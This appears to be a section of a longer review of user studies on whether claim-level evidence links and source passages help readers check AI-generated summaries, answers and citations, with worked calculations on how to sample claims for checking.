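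## Do claim-level links help people check AI text?

A link from a claim to its evidence is useful only if someone opens it and notices when the two don't match. The five studies of readers described here tested interfaces built around such evidence. Three measured whether people gave correct answers when the AI text was wrong, PaperTrail measured trust and editing, and the fifth asked clinicians for their opinions.

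### PaperTrail: less trust, the same amount of editing

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for asking a language model about a set of research papers. The system extracts claims from the papers in advance. When a user asks a question, the model writes an answer, splits it into claims and matches them with the papers' claims. The user can click on a claim in the answer to see the matching claim and its evidence. The interface also shows relevant claims that the answer omits, and a bar shows the share of relevant claims that it includes.

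The red cards are meant to reveal omissions, but a good short answer must leave out a lot, so a red card doesn't necessarily show a fault. The researchers' offline test measured how well the system extracts claims but not how well it matches them.

Twenty-six NASA researchers each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, using PaperTrail for one and ordinary source highlights for the other, in varying order. With source highlights, clicking on a sentence shows the original passage from the paper. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of the papers against likely criticism.

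| Measure | Source highlights | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Confidence in their own edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.53 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

People trusted the model less after using PaperTrail and found the interface harder to use, but they kept about as much of the draft. The study calculates reliance as

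reliance = 1 − (word changes between the draft and the final text) / (words in the longer of the two)

after removing common words such as "the". A score of 1 means that the person changed nothing of substance.

This formula doesn't measure how many errors people caught. Suppose someone changes "The fare cut caused the rise" to "The fare cut preceded the rise" in the night bus report. That corrects a serious overstatement, but it changes only one word, so if the formula counts 150 words in the draft, reliance is still 0.993. Someone who rewords half the draft for style and corrects nothing would score about 0.5. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the edited texts, so PaperTrail's users may have caught more errors, fewer or the same number.

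The fall in trust is also hard to interpret because the study doesn't report how accurate the answers were. The same model answered questions in both interfaces, so lower trust is an improvement only if people had trusted it too much before.

The conditions made careful checking difficult. The researchers advised people to spend about 20 minutes on each draft, although the four papers were unfamiliar and 11 to 16 pages long. PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to answer a new question, though people could choose prepared questions with instant answers. People sent about four messages per task with PaperTrail, so waiting could have taken up to six of their 20 minutes. Over half of the participants mentioned the lack of time, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint."

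The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study. Some rushed through without using the interface or typed gibberish, and others said the delays kept them from engaging with the information. These exclusions are reasonable for testing the idea behind PaperTrail, but they remove some of the people for whom the tool worked worst. With only 26 people left, the study could also have missed a moderate change in editing, so it is weak evidence that claim-level links don't affect what people do.

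### SymGen: faster checking of numbers

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, tested a simpler kind of link with a simpler task. In their method, SymGen, a language model writes references to table fields in place of values, and software fills in the values. When a reader hovers over a number in the text, its label appears and the matching table cell is highlighted.

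Sixty people recruited online each judged whether four summaries of basketball games were consistent with the match statistics. Two had links and two didn't. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing an error, which the researchers planted by swapping one reference for another with a slightly different value. They paid people extra for correct answers.

| Measure | No links | Links |
|---|---|---|
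| Time to decide | 2.50 minutes | 1.98 minutes |
| Ease of deciding (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 4.14 |
| Confidence in the answer (1 to 5) | 4.44 | 4.63 |

The links reduced checking time by about 20%, and people were equally likely to identify errors with and without them.

The way the researchers planted the errors may help explain why accuracy didn't improve. In one practice example, the summary gives Stephen Curry 38 points when he scored 37. The link on "38" leads to his team's three-point shooting percentage, which is 38. A reader who only compares the two numbers will see that they match. To catch the error, the reader has to notice that the link leads to the wrong statistic.

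SymGen prevents the model from miscopying a number, but Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the words around the number can still be wrong. In the night bus report, SymGen could link the number of boardings to the counter log, but not the word "caused".

### Traceable Text: more correct answers about real errors

A small study of AI-written medical summaries found the largest benefit. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) linked phrases in the summaries to the matching phrases in patients' medical notes. The errors in the summaries were real ones made by GPT-4. In one summary, GPT-4 wrote that a doctor had requested tests to monitor a patient's blood pressure, but the linked passage described her high blood pressure as stable.

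Twenty people completed the study, most of them recruited from a university's patient and family advisory council. They answered four questions about summaries that contained errors and four about summaries that experts had verified. They had links for half the questions in each set, and always saw the summary and the full note side by side. Each question had five options, and people had to select all the correct ones and no others, so guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

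| | No links | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summaries with errors | 12.5% | 70% |
| Time per question, summaries with errors | 2.9 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Correct answers, verified summaries | 75% | 90% |

The difference for verified summaries could be chance, but the difference for summaries with errors is too large to be chance. If each of the 20 people answered two questions per condition, the percentages correspond to 5 and 28 correct answers out of 40. People without links were usually wrong, even though a typical note had only about 300 words and they spent longer on it than people with links. They probably took their answers from the summary. They were about as confident as people with links, so a reader's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have checked properly.

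However, the questions were about the faulty passages, which told people where to look. The study shows that links help readers resolve a conflict between a summary and its source once they have a reason to look there, but not how often readers would find the conflict by themselves. It also used only four faulty summaries, which the researchers had selected.

The links can be wrong too. Clinicians reviewed 159 links that GPT-4 had produced and judged 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect. Checking each summary and note by hand took them 10 to 25 minutes, although a typical summary had only 150 words.

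### Passages work better than explanations

An interface can show the evidence itself or an AI's explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the two in a test of a data-extraction tool, which reads documents and fills in a table. In the test, 162 members of the public judged 15 answers taken from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had asked a model for plausible but incorrect versions.

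One group of 54 checked the answers against the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs that best matched each answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

The study gives the error-detection rates only in a chart, but the published averages imply them. If exactly 30% of answers are wrong, then

share of wrong answers caught = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

where accuracy is the share of correct judgements and acceptance is the share of answers that people accepted as correct. The last two columns of the table use this assumption, so they are estimates.

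| What people saw | Time per answer | Accuracy | Acceptance | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 91% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% | 98% |

Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, and the differences could be due to chance. But someone who accepted every answer would score 70%, so overall accuracy can hide a failure to catch wrong answers. People who read the explanations missed more than half of the wrong answers, significantly more than either of the other groups. They also trusted the AI that had produced the answers more (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3), although the answers were equally accurate in all three groups.

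The explanations were unusually one-sided because the researchers instructed the model to justify each answer. Participants, however, were told that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. An explanation that gave the evidence on both sides might do less harm. Still, a real system could easily produce a fluent defence of a wrong answer.

Passages saved time and seem to have made people more suspicious, since people shown them caught more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. Accuracy was similar in all three groups for short facts, such as a study's location, but for lists and summaries, such as the main finding, readers of the full article were more accurate than readers of the explanations. They were also slightly more accurate than the passage group, though that difference could be due to chance. Three paragraphs may not contain everything that a summary combines.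 Irons and colleagues call this comparison by answer type exploratory.

### What clinicians thought of "click to inspect"

*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) reports only users' opinions. Between November 2023 and January 2024, 46 medical students and doctors tried an interface for summaries of long patient records, using invented patients. Clicking a sentence in the summary opens the original note and highlights the best-matching sentence.

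The clinicians gave it an average of 86.25 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. When asked how likely they were to recommend it, 22 answered 9 or 10 out of 10, and six answered 6 or less. This gives a net promoter score of 35, which is the percentage of clinicians in the first group minus the percentage in the second. One participant liked being able to "verify the statements that matter" without interrupting their reading.

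The ratings are good, but Parambath and colleagues didn't measure how long checking took or whether anyone caught an error, and they didn't compare the interface with another one. They also hold shares in the company that makes the product. Ratings alone aren't enough, because people in the SymGen study found checking easier and felt slightly more confident but didn't find more errors.

The design also has risks that a usability survey wouldn't reveal. The software classes a summary sentence as "verified" if it is similar enough in meaning to a sentence in the note, but a close match doesn't necessarily support it, as with the similarity scores in conformal filtering. Showing only one source sentence could also hide a correction in the next one, as with the thumb splint in the medical notes.

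### Why links helped in some studies and not others

The four studies that measured more than opinions gave people very different jobs.

| Study | Task | Errors | How people reached the evidence | Result with links or passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torroba Hennigen and colleagues | Judge whether a summary matches a table | Planted wrong numbers | Hovering | Faster, equally accurate |
| Kambhamettu and colleagues | Answer questions about a note | Real errors, selected by the researchers | Hovering | Faster and more accurate |
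| Irons and colleagues | Accept or reject an answer | Planted wrong answers | Clicking | Faster, about equally accurate |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Improve a draft | Whatever errors the AI had made | Clicking, sometimes after a long wait | Less trust, similar amount of editing |

The benefits appeared when people had a specific question to answer, but in PaperTrail, participants had to decide for themselves what was wrong with a draft, find the evidence and rewrite the text. That task is closer to ordinary work, and it gives people many more chances to stop before correcting anything.

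When researchers plant errors in a text, they know where the errors are and can count the ones readers miss. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those a model makes on its own. PaperTrail used more realistic drafts but had no list of their errors, so it could not score the editing. In a better test, experts would first list the model's own errors in a draft, and researchers would then count how many of those errors readers correct with each interface.

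The effort of opening the evidence probably matters a lot. Hovering over a phrase takes a moment, and the answer is already on the screen. Waiting 90 seconds for a set of cards and then reading them in a crowded window is much more work, especially with a 20-minute target. Irons and colleagues excluded responses to articles where participants had opened too little of the evidence, so their results don't show how much this effort puts people off or how many would look at the evidence at all.

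The kind of claim also matters, because a reader can check a number against one table cell, while an interpretation may depend on a whole article. Neither these studies nor the experiments on argument maps tested whether readers notice when true claims don't justify a conclusion.

### Which claims to check

Few readers will check every claim in a long report. Readers in the passage group took 33 seconds per answer. Even at that rate, checking 200 claims would take an hour and 50 minutes, and those readers were checking short articles written for the public.

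Suppose that 10 of the 200 claims are wrong and a reader checks 30 at random, which would take about 17 minutes at the same speed. The chance that all 30 are correct is

190/200 × 189/199 × … × 161/171 ≈ 0.19

so the reader has about an 81% chance of checking at least one wrong claim. That sounds reassuring, but on average the sample contains only 1.5 of the 10 errors. If the report's conclusion rests on one particular wrong claim, the chance of checking that claim is just 30/200, or 15%. To raise it to 95%, the reader would have to check 190 claims.

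Checking the most important claims first works much better. Suppose the reader can identify five claims that the conclusion depends on, and one of them is wrong. The reader checks those five and then 25 others at random.

| | 30 random claims | 5 key claims and 25 random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of checking the wrong claim behind the conclusion | 15% | 100% |
| Chance of checking at least one of the other nine errors | 78% | 72% |

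The reader loses very little by checking the key claims first. A record of which claims depend on which could help the reader find them by working backwards from the conclusion.

Random checks are still useful for judging the report as a whole, because the claims a reader considers important may not be typical of the rest. But 30 claims is a small sample. If a report had 17 wrong claims, a random check of 30 would miss all of them about 6% of the time.

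All of this assumes that readers recognise the error when they check a wrong claim. If they caught only 74% of the wrong claims they checked, as in the full-article group, the chance of finding at least one error in a random sample of 30 would fall from 81% to about 70%. If they caught 41%, as in the explanation group, it would fall to about 47%. Those rates come from a different task, but they show that a bad interface can undo much of the benefit of checking.

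Prioritising also has limits, even with better links. The most important claims may be inferences, as C4 and C5 are in the night bus report, and readers can't find a fact that the report omits by choosing from a list of its claims.

### How reviewers check citations

Experts who review research papers also check citations selectively. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203 researchers with reviewing experience in AI and human-computer interaction. The interviewees considered checking citations a lower priority than other parts of a review, and they differed in which kinds they chose to check. The study relies on participants' own accounts, so it doesn't show how many bad citations they miss.

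Reviewers get little guidance on which citations to check. Fang and colleagues examined the instructions for six major conferences and found that only one encouraged reviewers to look up citations, without suggesting which or how many. They also cite an analysis in which the average paper at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, went from about 15 citations in the 1980s to more than 80 in 2024. Checking 80 citations at 33 seconds each would take 44 minutes, even if someone had already found the right passage in every source.

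One of their examples is a short letter from 1980, which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotic drugs and had no history of addiction. Authors have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids aren't addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citations acknowledged that the letter covered only hospital patients. A reviewer who opened the letter would find a sentence that seems to support the claim, and in a quick check could miss that the letter didn't cover people who take the drugs at home.

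Software can do some of the searching. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) presents a tool that finds the sentences with citations in a paper, downloads the cited sources and shows the relevant passages beside the text. It also labels each claim as supported, partly supported, not supported or undecided, and explains why. The median run took about 11 minutes, during which a reviewer could do other work.

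The tool can't always get the evidence. In a test of 992 references, it retrieved the full text of 57.6%, with rates ranging from 86% in computer science and physics to 35% in biomedicine. More than half of the missing papers had no free copy online. Across eight papers, the tool's verdicts matched a human annotator's 71% of the time. In most disagreements, the tool rated a claim "partly supported" where the annotator rated it "supported". This is safer than overstating support, but it gives reviewers more claims to check.

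The tool shows both a passage and a verdict with an explanation, and Irons and colleagues found that the two affect readers very differently. A useful test would show reviewers the passage first and reveal the verdict only after they have made a decision. Mocan and colleagues surveyed 11 reviewers about their acceptance of the tool, but that can't show whether it helps them catch more bad citations.
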